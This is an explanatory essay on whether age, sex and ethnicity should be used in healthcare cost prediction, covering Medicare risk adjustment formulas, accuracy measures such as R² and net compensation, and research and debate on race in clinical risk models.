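# Should age, sex and ethnicity be used to predict healthcare costs?

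## What does a healthcare cost model predict, and who acts on the prediction?

A healthcare cost model uses statistics or machine learning to predict how much a person's healthcare will cost, usually over the coming year. Insurers, governments and health systems apply these models to many millions of people. Whether age, sex and ethnicity (here, the race and ethnicity categories in health records) should be inputs depends a good deal on how the prediction is used. The same prediction can be used to decide how much a health plan is paid, which patients a nurse calls or what a policy costs, and an error affects different people in each case.

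### Bills, flat payments and sick patients

Cost models learn from claims data, the billing records that hospitals, doctors and pharmacies send to insurers. A medical claim lists diagnosis codes, procedure codes and amounts of money, and a pharmacy claim lists drugs and amounts. In *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models*, Morid and Sheng (2025) describe an imaginary patient's three days of care. On the first day she sees a provider who records her diagnoses, runs a lab test and gives her a drug. On the second she sees two providers, then goes to a pharmacy, and on the third she visits the original provider twice. The insurer receives five dated claims for these six encounters.

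Insurance claims leave out doctors' notes, so an analyst cannot tell whether one appointment led to another, or in what order the events of a single day happened. A diagnosis also enters the data only when somebody sees the patient and bills for it, so a person with untreated diabetes who never visits a doctor looks healthy in claims data. Insurers use claims anyway, because no other record gathers a patient's dealings with every provider.

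Under capitation, a payer gives a health plan or clinic a fixed sum for each enrolled person, whatever care that person uses. The older arrangement, fee-for-service, pays for each test and visit, which rewards providers for doing more of them. Capitation removes that reward because the plan keeps whatever it doesn't spend. But costs are very uneven across people. Morid and Sheng cite an estimate that about 5% of Americans account for about half of the country's healthcare spending. If a plan received the national average for everyone, members in that 5% would cost it an average of about ten times the payment, and the rest would average a little over half the payment.

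A plan in that position has a reason to avoid sick people. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Health Risk Assessment and Risk Adjustment in the Context of Health Equity* (2022) describes how a plan can do this even where the law requires it to accept everyone. The plan can charge patients a large share of the price of the drugs that treat a costly disease, or keep the doctors who treat that disease out of its network. Patients who need those drugs or doctors then enroll somewhere else. Morid and Sheng add that an underpaid plan may skip necessary tests and procedures for the patients who stay.

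Risk adjustment is the standard remedy. The payer raises or lowers the capitation payment according to each person's predicted cost, so that a member with heart failure brings in roughly what people with heart failure cost on average, and the plan has little reason to prefer healthier people. The method aims only to match average costs, so nobody has to predict which member will break a hip, provided the plan enrolls enough people for such costs to average out. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, risk adjustment should reflect the relative risk of people with similar characteristics, and it generally covers predictable risks but not random ones. The earliest risk adjustment models relied mainly on age and gender, and later ones added diagnoses, prescriptions and past use of care.

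### Who acts on the prediction, and who pays for a mistake

The best-documented use of these predictions is in paying health plans and clinics. According to *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026), the US government used one family of risk scores to adjust payments, fully or partly, for at least 65 million people in 2024. About 33 million of them were in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare (the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people) pays by capitation. Another 21 million bought insurance on the Affordable Care Act exchanges. The remaining 11 million were patients of accountable care organizations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that earn a bonus if their patients' total costs stay below a target. Higher risk scores raise the target, so a group does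 not lose its bonus merely for taking sicker patients.

If the predicted cost of some kind of patient is too low, the plan or clinic loses money, and the patient is then harmed if the plan responds by narrowing its network or skimping on her care. If the prediction is too high, whoever funds the payment overpays, and in Medicare Advantage that is the public. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives two reasons for these overpayments in its 2025 report to Congress, *The Medicare Advantage program*. Plans record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do, and they attract people who cost less than their scores predict. The second can happen without any effort by the plans, because some people use less care than others in the same health. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, MedPAC put the overpayment from this favorable selection at $38 billion for 2024.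 On the exchanges, money moves from insurers with low-risk members to insurers with high-risk members and the transfers sum to zero, so an insurer's competitors fund any overpayment it receives.

Insurers and health systems also use predictions to choose patients for extra care, such as a program that coordinates treatment for people with several chronic illnesses. Places are limited, so the program takes patients from the top of a list ranked by predicted cost. Adding $500 to everyone's prediction would leave the list unchanged, but subtracting $500 from one group's predictions would exclude those of its members who were just above the cutoff. A patient whose prediction is too low bears nearly all of the harm. She may never learn that there was a list, and because no plan loses money that quarter, nobody has a financial reason to complain on her behalf. The problem is worse for groups whose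 past spending understates their need. A prediction that is too high wastes a place on someone who will gain little from it.

Insurers can also use predicted costs to set premiums. A customer whose costs are overestimated then pays too much or goes without insurance. When costs are underestimated, the insurer bears the loss, and so do its other customers once it raises prices to recover. Many markets restrict this use. The American Academy of Actuaries describes rules that forbid insurers to refuse applicants or charge them more for poor health, and laws differ on which personal attributes may affect the price. Under such rules, cost prediction is still used in risk adjustment, which has to cover the extra cost of sick customers because insurers cannot charge them more.

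A high predicted cost for 80-year-olds makes a plan that receives risk-adjusted payments more willing to enroll them, but it makes their insurance expensive when used to set premiums. A group may therefore want the model to predict higher costs for one use and lower costs for another, so whether an attribute helps or harms the group depends on what the prediction is for.

### How Medicare turns age, sex and diagnoses into dollars

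The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, publishes its payment formula in full, which makes it a convenient specimen. The method is least-squares regression. Each input is a yes-or-no indicator: woman aged 75 to 79, diabetes with chronic complications, heart failure, and so on. Every indicator has a coefficient in dollars, and a person's predicted spending is the sum of the coefficients that apply:

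predicted spending = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it does not. The analyst takes a large set of people whose spending is already known and chooses the b's that minimize the sum of squared errors. Each error is a person's actual spending minus their predicted spending.

Much of the argument over protected attributes depends on one property of least squares. When a group has its own freely fitted coefficient, its prediction errors add up to zero in the data used for fitting. If women aged 75 to 79 cost $100 more on average than the formula predicted, raising their coefficient slightly would reduce the sum of squared errors, so the formula could not be the least-squares fit. The average prediction for every group with an indicator therefore equals that group's mean spending in the fitting data, but this is not guaranteed for a group without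 an indicator.

CMS fitted the current version to diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, and then divided each coefficient by $10,402.34 so that a score of 1.0 stands for an average beneficiary. The table in CMS (2023) gives these factors for a woman of 77 who lives at home, is not on Medicaid (the program for people with low incomes), and has both diabetes with chronic complications and heart failure:

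| Component | Factor | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 75–79 | 0.465 | $4,837 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | $1,727 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | $3,745 |
| Extra for having both diseases | 0.112 | $1,165 |
| Total | 1.103 | $11,474 |

A man of the same age with the same illnesses would score 1.140, because his age-and-sex factor is 0.502. The difference is worth $385. The factors for women and men are almost equal at ages 65 to 69 (0.330 and 0.332) and furthest apart at 95 and over (0.742 and 0.896). The table has no factor for ethnicity.

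The diagnosis part uses 115 groups of codes, which CMS calls hierarchical condition categories. "Hierarchical" means that a severe form of a disease cancels the milder ones. For example, a patient with cancer that has spread to the lung gets 4.209 for that and nothing more for a less serious tumor. CMS also adds 0.050 for people with five conditions, rising to 0.728 for those with ten or more. If the regression produces a negative factor, CMS sets it to zero.

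Age and sex count for much more in the prediction when diagnoses are missing. CMS uses no diagnoses to score people who are too new to Medicare to have a full year of records. In the table for these new enrollees, a woman aged 75 to 79 who is not on Medicaid and did not first qualify through disability has a factor of 0.901, nearly twice the 0.465 in the main formula. Her factor is higher because it must also cover the average cost of all the illnesses that the new-enrollee formula cannot take into account, not because her age and sex affect her health any differently. A coefficient in a cost model always depends on which other variables the analyst included, so it is a mistake to read 0.465 as the cost of being a 77-year-old woman.

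*Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* (Carlin, Feldman and Jung, 2026) reports that demographic factors supply 42.5% of the average score. Everybody has an age and a sex, and these factors account for the baseline spending of people with no listed illness. They can therefore make up a large share of the average score while doing little to distinguish people with high costs from people with low costs.

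CMS converts the score to a payment by multiplying it by a base amount, which Shenfeld and colleagues put at $12,963 a year for 2024, before adjustments for region and quality. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps the same formula for 2027. Before multiplying, CMS divides the score by 1.079 to keep the average in traditional Medicare at 1.0, then subtracts 5.9% because private plans record diagnoses more thoroughly. This lowers the 77-year-old woman's score from 1.103 to about 0.96. CMS had proposed a version with newer data but held it back to give the market time to adjust, though it conceded that a model becomes less accurate as it ages.

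The formula predicts what a person with those characteristics would have cost in traditional Medicare, at 2019 patterns of care. It does not predict how much care she should have, or what she will cost the private plan that receives the money, which can negotiate, require referrals and refuse authorizations. When Carlin and colleagues refitted the formula with records from the private plans, pricing the services on a standard fee schedule, the average score of those plans' members was 8.9% lower than with coefficients from traditional Medicare.

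### How to measure the errors

In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) built a close copy of Medicare's regression, using an earlier set of 86 disease categories, and tested it on 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare. Their results illustrate the usual measures used to judge such models.

R² is the share of the variation in spending between people that a model explains:

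R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from mean spending)

A model that predicted the overall mean for everyone would score 0%, and a perfect model would score 100%. Reitsma and colleagues' model scored 12.7%. Mean absolute error is a simpler measure. It is the average difference in dollars between predicted and actual spending, ignoring whether the prediction was too high or too low. Their model's was $8,359, slightly more than the sample's mean spending of $8,345.

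An R² this low means the model largely fails to predict individual spending, because much of next year's spending depends on events that can't be foreseen from anyone's records. Spending is also highly skewed. The median was only $2,421, and a small number of very large bills pull the mean far above it. These bills dominate R² because it squares the errors, so missing one patient by $200,000 counts as much as missing 400 patients by $10,000 each. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a real improvement for everyone except the costliest patients may therefore barely change R². Mean absolute error is less sensitive to extremes, but both measures describe the whole population, so neither shows whether the errors are concentrated in one group.

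Net compensation is a group's mean predicted spending minus its mean actual spending. A positive value means the formula overcompensates plans that enroll the group, and a negative value means it undercompensates them. In the sample that Reitsma and colleagues used, Black beneficiaries spent $7,734 on average, and the regression predicted $691 more. American Indian and Alaska Native beneficiaries spent $9,043 on average, and it predicted $448 less. Ethnicity was not an input, so fitting the regression did not force either group's errors to average to zero. These averages matter more to a plan with thousands of members than errors for individuals do, because random errors tend to cancel out and a predictable shortfall of $448 per person does not. Positive net compensation does not show that a group gets the care it needs, because it only compares predicted spending with actual spending.

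CMS prefers the predictive ratio, which is predicted spending divided by actual spending, and treats anything between 0.90 and 1.10 as accurate. The ratio for Black beneficiaries is 1.09, which would just meet that standard.

Published values of this measure can conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that Medicare's formula overpredicts costs by 46% for the 47% of people in its main segment who have no listed condition. But in the CMS table, the tenth of that segment with the lowest predicted risk has a ratio of 0.977, a slight underprediction. With the published factors, only people without a listed condition can score that low. The two figures may come from different populations or years. Until someone reconciles them, the 46% is a weak basis for estimating how much plans gain from healthy members.

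### Two invented groups

Real data mix illness, access to care and chance, so this example uses an invented population in which illness and access are known and chance plays no part. Groups A and B have equal numbers of people, and 40% of A and 60% of B are ill. Everyone's spending starts at $2,000 a year, and illness adds $3,000. Members of B have poorer access to care, perhaps because the nearest clinic is far away, so each spends $1,000 less than a member of A in the same health.

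| | Spending if healthy | Spending if ill | Share ill | Mean spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $2,000 | $5,000 | 40% | $3,200 |
| Group B | $1,000 | $4,000 | 60% | $2,800 |
| Group B, if it had A's access | $2,000 | $5,000 | 60% | $3,800 |

Suppose an analyst fits a least-squares model to the actual spending of both groups and gives it two inputs, whether a person is ill and whether the person belongs to B. The regression recovers the rule that generated the numbers:

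predicted spending = $2,000 + $3,000 (if ill) − $1,000 (if in B)

Every prediction is exactly right, so R² is 100%, mean absolute error is zero, and net compensation is zero for each group. A plan paid these amounts would get $3,200 for the average member of A and $2,800 for the average member of B. Yet B is the sicker group, and its members would spend $3,800 on average if they could reach a doctor as easily as members of A can.

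## How much accuracy do age, sex and ethnicity add?

In Medicare data, age and sex alone explain about 1% of the variation in spending between people. Diagnoses explain more than ten times as much, and a marker for ethnicity would add roughly a hundredth of a percentage point. The share of variation explained, or R², is a poor guide to which demographic inputs to use, because a payment formula can be wrong by several hundred dollars a person for a whole ethnic group with little effect on R².

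### From demographics to diagnoses

From 1985 to 1999, Medicare paid private plans with a formula that used only demographic information. In 2000 CMS added one diagnosis per patient, the most serious one behind any hospital stay in the previous year. In 2004 it added diagnoses from doctors' offices and outpatient clinics. CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) gives the R² of each version:

| Payment years | Health information in the formula | R² |
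|---|---|---|
| 1985–1999 | None | 0.8% |
| 2000–2003 | Most serious hospital diagnosis | 5.5% |
| 2004–2006 | Hospital, clinic and doctors' diagnoses | 9.8% |
| 2024 onward | The same sources, regrouped, with newer data | 13.6% |

CMS calculated the first three figures on the same sample, so the rise from 0.8% to 9.8% comes from adding diagnoses, not from a change in the population. The last figure comes from newer data and covers only people over 65 who live at home and are not on Medicaid. CMS fits separate coefficients for five other groups living at home, such as disabled people on Medicaid. The current R² across all six groups ranges from 11.6% to 18.9%.

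Even 0.8% probably overstates how much age and sex add, because the 2000 formula's demographics also included Medicaid eligibility and whether a person had first qualified through disability, much as the old formula's had.

Under the demographic formula, Medicare paid private plans the same for a healthy 80-year-old as for one with heart failure. In the 1990s these plans' members were generally healthier than people in traditional Medicare, and research cited by CMS found that the plans raised Medicare's total spending as a result.

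The current formula still relies on age and sex alone for the 47% of people in its main segment who have no listed condition. Shenfeld and colleagues ranked these people by predicted cost and by actual cost, then compared the two rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the formula scored 0.08. Their machine-learning model scored 0.59 for the same kind of patient. It also uses age and sex, but adds nearly all diagnosis codes, including minor ones such as urinary tract infections.

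Across all patients, the machine-learning model had an R² of 12.1%, against 11.0% for Medicare's formula on the same data. The gain looks small beside the improvement in ranking because a few enormous bills dominate R². (The 11.0% is lower than CMS's own figure, perhaps because the study left out people who died.)

These comparisons don't measure how much accuracy age and sex add to a formula that already includes diagnoses. They probably add less than they explain alone, because older people have more diagnoses, so age and diagnoses partly predict the same costs. This overlap is also why the factor for a woman in her late seventies is so much higher in the new-enrollee formula.

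### What claims achieve without demographics

Past spending is another obvious input, since people with large bills this year often have large bills next year. But if capitation payments were based on it, a plan could raise its future payments by spending more now. Shenfeld and colleagues warn of a similar problem with using past care and prescriptions in Medicare's formula. The objection is weaker when a health system uses the predictions only to find patients for extra care.

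Morid and Sheng built a model that uses past costs and the rest of each year's claims record to predict the next year's spending. Their data covered about 111,000 Medicare patients in Utah from 2015 to 2018. The model has separate channels for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. In the first three, it turns each day's codes into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar codes. A recurrent neural network then processes the days in each channel in order, accounting for the gaps between them. Another layer gives more weight to the days that help most with the prediction, and the final layer combines the four channels into a dollar amount.

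The model's average percentage error was 46.8%, compared with 62.3% for the best earlier cost model and 89.3% for a linear regression on yearly totals. Morid and Sheng also adapted a network designed for other medical predictions to predict costs, and its error was 59.4%. Much of the model's improvement came from keeping the channels separate, which alone cut the error in a basic version of the model from 62.9% to 54.2%.

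These percentages aren't comparable to R². The measure divides each person's error by that person's actual spending, so a model that predicted zero for everyone would have an error of 100%. Predicting $1,000 for someone who costs $200 counts as a 400% error, while predicting $50,000 for someone who costs $250,000 counts as 80%. Patients with low spending therefore have a large influence on this measure, and those with high spending dominate R².

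Morid and Sheng used no data on age, gender or ethnicity, and they name this as a limitation. Their result shows how much a better use of claims can achieve, but not whether demographics would have improved the model further. It also does not show how much past costs contribute, because the model they compared with earlier work always included them. An earlier network that used costs as a monthly series did much better than one that used them as fixed totals (62.3% against 78.9%, where lower is better), but the two networks also differed in design.

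### Adding the neighborhood

In a cleaner experiment, *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators* (Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues, 2020) changed only the inputs for each prediction method. The study used 2016 records to predict 2017 spending for 1.18 million privately insured Americans aged 18 to 64. It tested a linear regression and a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. One version of each used age, sex and diagnoses, and the other added 17 facts about the person's ZIP code, including income, unemployment, the share of people without insurance and the shares who were Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and White.

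| | Without ZIP code data | With ZIP code data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, R² | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Machine learning, R² | 0.388 | 0.387 |
| Linear regression, mean absolute error | $6,992 | $6,991 |
| Machine learning, mean absolute error | $6,637 | $6,634 |

The 17 variables made practically no difference to overall accuracy, while the change of method raised R² by about six percentage points. (These R² values are far above Medicare's, but the population is younger and the researchers capped each person's spending at $400,000, so the levels are not comparable.)

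Adding social data did change the errors for particular groups. In the ZIP codes with the most uninsured people, the machine-learning model undercompensated members by an average of $516 without social data and overcompensated them by $83 with it. The average prediction for these members therefore rose by $599. Irvin and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap, but this doesn't cast doubt on the increase, because both versions were predicting for the same people, whose actual spending cancels out of the comparison. The overlap leaves uncertain how close the predictions came to the right level.

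The social data did not improve the predictions everywhere. In the areas with the most families in deep poverty, the model already overcompensated members by $331, and adding the social data raised this to $510.

This is only indirect evidence about ethnicity. A Black member in a mostly White ZIP code gets the same values as her White neighbors, so the experiment did not test what a person's own ethnicity would add. It did not test what age and sex add either, since every version included them. In the linear regression, age and sex had some of the largest standardized coefficients, whereas diagnoses such as kidney disease and anemia ranked highest in the machine-learning model. Neither ranking measures how much accuracy a model would lose without age and sex.

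### Why a large group error barely changes R²

The effect of adding a group marker can be estimated with a short formula. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the population, and a model's average error for the group differs by d dollars from its average error for everyone else. Adding a marker for the group brings both average errors to zero, which removes p(1 − p)d² from the average squared error. Dividing by the variance of spending, Var(Y), which is the square of the standard deviation, gives the gain in R²:

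gain in R² ≈ p(1 − p)d² ÷ Var(Y)

This figure is exact for least squares if the marker is uncorrelated with the other inputs. If they are correlated, the regression also adjusts its other coefficients, and the gain is larger. It equals the figure above divided by 1 − r, where r is the share of the marker's variation that the other inputs explain.

The invented groups A and B provide a check. A regression that knows only who is ill predicts $1,600 for healthy people and $4,400 for ill ones. On average it is $480 too high for B and $480 too low for A, so d is $960. Half the population is in B, and the variance of spending is 2,200,000. The formula gives:

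0.5 × 0.5 × 960² ÷ 2,200,000 = 0.105

Illness explains 4% of the variation in group membership, leaving 96% unexplained. Dividing 0.105 by 0.96 gives 0.109, which matches the true gain of 10.9 percentage points when adding the marker raises R² from 89.1% to 100%.

Real spending varies far more. In the Medicare sample that Reitsma and colleagues used, the regression was $691 too high for Black beneficiaries and $129 too low for White beneficiaries, a gap of $820. Black beneficiaries are about 6% of the two groups combined, and the standard deviation of spending is $18,581. So the gain from adding a marker would be:

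0.06 × 0.94 × 820² ÷ 18,581² ≈ 0.0001

R² would rise from 12.70% to 12.71%. The true gain is probably a little larger, because the regression included each person's county, which helps predict ethnicity. But even if the other inputs explained half the variation in the ethnicity marker, the gain would be only 0.02 percentage points.

The gap of $691 per person still adds up to $169 million a year across the 244,408 Black beneficiaries in the data, which come from a one-in-five sample of traditional Medicare. An ethnicity marker would add a full percentage point to R² only if the gap were about $7,800 per person, nearly as much as the average beneficiary spends in a year. No plausible ethnic difference in prediction errors is that large, so a study that measures only R² will almost always find that ethnicity adds nothing.

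The same arithmetic applies to the ZIP code experiment. People in the areas with the most uninsured residents made up 11.6% of those tested, and the model's average error for them differed from its average error for everyone else by about $584. Removing that gap would add about 0.00006 to R², too little to show at three decimal places.

If the $385 difference between men and women in their late seventies applied at every age, removing sex from Medicare's formula would lower R² by about 0.0001. This is a rough estimate because the actual difference varies with age. Still, sex appears to add about as little to R² as ethnicity would, so Medicare's reason for using sex but not ethnicity must be something other than R².

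### A direct test, on hospital admissions

Studies that fit the same cost model with and without each patient's own ethnicity are hard to find. The nearest recent test is of hospital admission, in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026). Licoppe, An and colleagues used 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department to train two neural networks to predict whether each patient would be admitted. Both networks used age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and a few other facts, but only one used race. Identical networks can end up with different predictions by chance, so the researchers gave both the same starting weights wherever they could, trained them on the same batches of data and repeated this 50 times.

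Adding race barely improved the predictions. Both networks were right for 76.8% of visits, and the probability that a network ranked a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who went home was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it.

But including race raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. These changes nearly cancel out when weighted by the size of each group. When Licoppe and colleagues made the groups equal in size and then shuffled the race labels between patients, the average changes shrank to less than one point, which is good evidence that the labels caused the original changes.

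The network with race also identified slightly fewer of the patients whom the hospital later admitted, 59.2% compared with 61.3%, but correctly predicted slightly more often that the other patients would not be admitted. A hospital that reserved beds using these predictions would therefore treat some patients differently depending on which network it chose, even though the two are equally accurate overall.

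Admission is a yes-or-no outcome and spending is an amount, so the size of these shifts can't be used to estimate how large they would be in a cost model. But hospital stays account for much of the highest spending, and doctors' decisions affect both admission and spending. A cost model's predictions for each group would therefore probably shift too, even if its R² stayed the same.

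## Should a model use every attribute that predicts?

Ethnicity can shift a whole group's predictions while barely changing R², so accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to include it. Doctors and economists have argued for years over the same question in tools that predict disease, where they usually call the attribute race. Most of the general arguments on both sides come from that dispute, and some depend on conditions that a cost model doesn't meet.

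### The argument for using everything

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that patients of every race do better when doctors use every variable that predicts illness, race included. In their model, a clinician must choose between two treatments for a patient who may or may not be ill. She already uses some facts about the patient, such as age, and has to decide whether to use one more, such as race. She knows the probability of illness, p, among patients with the same facts, and she picks the treatment with the higher expected value:

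expected value = p × (value if ill) + (1 − p) × (value if healthy)

Using race changes a clinician's estimate of a patient's risk, because she then averages over a narrower set of patients. Suppose a screening test costs $100 and catching a case early is worth $7,000. A clinician has 1,000 patients of the same age and weight, of whom 900 belong to a racial group with a 1% risk of the disease and 100 to a group with a 2% risk. If she ignores race, she estimates everyone's risk at 1.1%, so the test is worth $77 per patient and she screens nobody. If she uses race, the test is worth $70 per patient in the larger group and $140 in the smaller one. She screens the 100 patients in the smaller group, for an average gain of $40 each, and the other 900 get the same care as before.

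The general proof is that a clinician can always ignore an extra fact, so knowing it cannot make her decisions worse on average. Manski and colleagues also show that the average gain per patient is the share of patients whose best treatment changes, multiplied by the average improvement for those patients. In the example, that is 10% × $40, or $4 per patient. The gain is zero if nobody's treatment changes, however well the variable predicts.

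Race can predict illness without causing it, because it is correlated with income, exposure to pollution, ancestry or the quality of earlier care, and doctors often have no record of those. Better measures can make race redundant. Manski and colleagues cite a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood protein called cystatin C, and adding race doesn't improve its estimates.

They also use an invented example to show how equal treatment can hurt everyone. Black patients do best on a dose of 4, which gives them a health score of 8, and White patients do best on a dose of 2, which gives them 10. Giving everyone a dose of 3.5 would close the gap but leave both groups at 7.75.

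Critics often point out that racial differences in health come from unequal treatment over a lifetime. Manski and colleagues respond with a second version of the model, in which society can first spend money on prevention, defined broadly enough to include minimum wages and reparations. However well or badly society does this, a clinician who later treats the patient still does best by using everything she knows. On this view, ignoring information in the clinic is a poor way to make up for earlier failures.

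The proof assumes that the clinician wants what is best for the patient and knows the true probabilities. It also assumes that the outcome in the data is the one that matters to the patient, rather than a stand-in for it, and that treating one patient takes nothing away from another. The clinician must also classify a patient's race as the people who collected the data would have. Manski and colleagues say that a mismatch would need a more complex analysis, which they do not attempt.

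### Crude labels and group averages

David Jones, a Harvard professor of the culture of medicine, objects that such tools force patients into a few categories. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, he asks where Asian and Hispanic patients belong in a formula that separates only Black from White. He also cites Barack Obama, who identifies as Black and has a White mother. Jones says the race adjustment in the older kidney formula reflects a gene variant found in West Africa, where Obama has no ancestry, so the formula is more likely to misdiagnose him.

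Manski accepts that the categories miss such differences but thinks they still help overall. His model partly supports this view. A crude label is less useful than a precise one, and some people will get worse care because of it, but a clinician who knows the true average risk for everyone with that label still makes better decisions on average than one who ignores the label.

This reply no longer works if the label means something different in the data than in the clinic. Jessica Cerdeña, a researcher at the University of Connecticut, asks whether doctors should judge race by appearance, which would be racial profiling, or ask patients, whose answers may not match how other people have treated them. Lung testing has this problem. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, report that the data behind the standard equations mix patients' own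 descriptions with labels from investigators, who at some sites gave every participant the same race. In their survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 22% to 43% of respondents, depending on the tool, did not see themselves in its categories.

Jones also complains that doctors apply population data to individuals "in a simple-minded way". But every prediction about a person relies on group averages. Medicare's formula, for example, predicts that a 77-year-old woman with heart failure will cost the average for women like her. Manski therefore challenges critics to explain why doctors may use other characteristics they observe, but not race. The economist Andrew Briggs, whom Manski and colleagues quote, answers that race is a proxy for a wide range of other factors, many of them probably social and economic. This is a good reason to measure those factors directly, but a weaker reason to ignore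 race until someone does.

Manski and Mullahy regard the use of race as temporary, until better measures replace it, and Manski guesses it might last another twenty years. Jones replies that people have been promising better measures for twenty years, and that nobody works hard on them because race is so easy to use. The history of the kidney formula gives him some support. Researchers published race-free versions in 2021, after activists had begun pressing medical societies to drop race.

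### Race as false biology

A more serious objection is that a race term can make an injury look like a natural difference between groups. Doctors judge a lung test by comparing how much air the patient breathes out with the normal amount for a person of that age, sex and height. Race-specific equations set a lower normal amount for Black patients, so a Black patient's lungs look healthier than those of a White patient who breathes out the same amount. If pollution or dangerous work caused part of the difference between the groups, the equation treats the damage as normal, and doctors may diagnose the patient too late.

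Manski's theorem doesn't apply here because the equation predicts a standard, which the race term changes, rather than an outcome that matters to the patient. Cost predictions can have the same problem, since a group's low past spending can come to look normal for that group.

Taking race out does not produce a neutral standard either. The equation that American and European lung societies now recommend averages four racial groups with equal weight. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that using it is equivalent to assuming that harmful social conditions cause 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and White adults. An earlier study led by Adibi estimated the share at about 26%. The 62% is a by-product of the averaging rather than a figure anyone chose.

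They also show that you can't tell which equation is right from how well it predicts. They tested a deliberately absurd equation that assigns the same normal lung volume to everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. Among people with lung problems or at risk of them, its scores predicted death within ten years far better than the serious equations did. The probability of ranking a person who died as higher-risk than one who survived was 0.79, against 0.64 for the averaged equation and 0.60 for the race-specific one. The likely reason is that lung volume falls with age, so a score that doesn't correct for age partly measures how old someone is.

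Whom the adjustment helps also depends on how the lung test is used. The adjustment hides disease in a clinic, but it protects people from exclusion when employers use the test to screen workers. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency required a race-specific adjustment when employers tested workers exposed to cotton dust, because without it more Black applicants would have failed the test and lost the job.

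Jones and Cerdeña also fear that doctors who use race give everyone else a reason to think race is biologically real. This harm falls on people outside the consulting room, so a model of one clinician and one patient can't include it, and its size is unknown. The public does not seem very worried. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey, 75% of respondents were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a medical calculator, but only 47% with a postal code. Their comfort isn't evidence that using race is harmless, since people who already believe in biological races would presumably be the most comfortable with it.

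### Who gets less care?

Critics also warn that many race-adjusted tools may direct attention and resources toward White patients (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones 2020, quoted by Manski and colleagues). One example is the American Heart Association's score for the risk of death in hospital patients with heart failure, which added three points for anyone who was not Black. This made Black patients appear to be at lower risk, so a doctor who followed the score would have been less likely to refer them to a cardiologist. The association gave no reason for the adjustment.

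The older kidney formula had a similar effect. It gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood test result. According to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), this delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

However, the same adjustment helped some Black patients. Manski and colleagues cite evidence that more of them received metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors withhold when kidney function looks too low. Other researchers have warned that removing race could lead hospitals to reject more Black kidney donors and to give some patients weaker chemotherapy. A higher estimate of kidney function helps patients who need a drug that failing kidneys can't clear but hurts those who need a transplant, so a formula that shifts every estimate in the same direction can't help both groups.

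### What happens when a disease model loses race

The theorem shows that an extra variable can't hurt under its assumptions, but it doesn't show how much the variable helps. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, measured the benefit in survey and laboratory data on about 18,000 American adults. As in the example above, they assumed that a test costs $100 and that each case found brings a benefit of $7,000.

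A model that predicted diabetes from only age and body mass index was badly wrong for some groups. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes, while among White patients with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% did. The errors persisted when the researchers added income, insurance, family history and several other variables. Adding race and ethnicity largely removed them.

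Yet better predictions were worth only about $1.50 per person. Asian patients gained just under $8 each and White patients $1.60, mostly by avoiding unnecessary tests, while Black and Hispanic patients gained about five cents. The screening advice stayed the same for 84% of Asian patients and at least 93% of every other group. Where it changed, the patient's risk was close to the cutoff, where the test is worth about as much as it costs. *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (Gotkine, 2024) describes a later study by Coots and others that also found smaller benefits than expected for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. A modest loss of trust in doctors could outweigh a benefit this small.

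Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, reached a conclusion more favorable to using race. They followed 4,230 patients of a Californian health system after bowel cancer surgery and predicted whose cancer would return within three years. Patients with a predicted risk of at least 5% would get closer monitoring. The table compares the model without race and ethnicity with one that included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage.

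| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
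| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

(False alarms are the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model flagged. Net benefit is the share of the greatest possible benefit that the model achieved, after a deduction for false alarms.)

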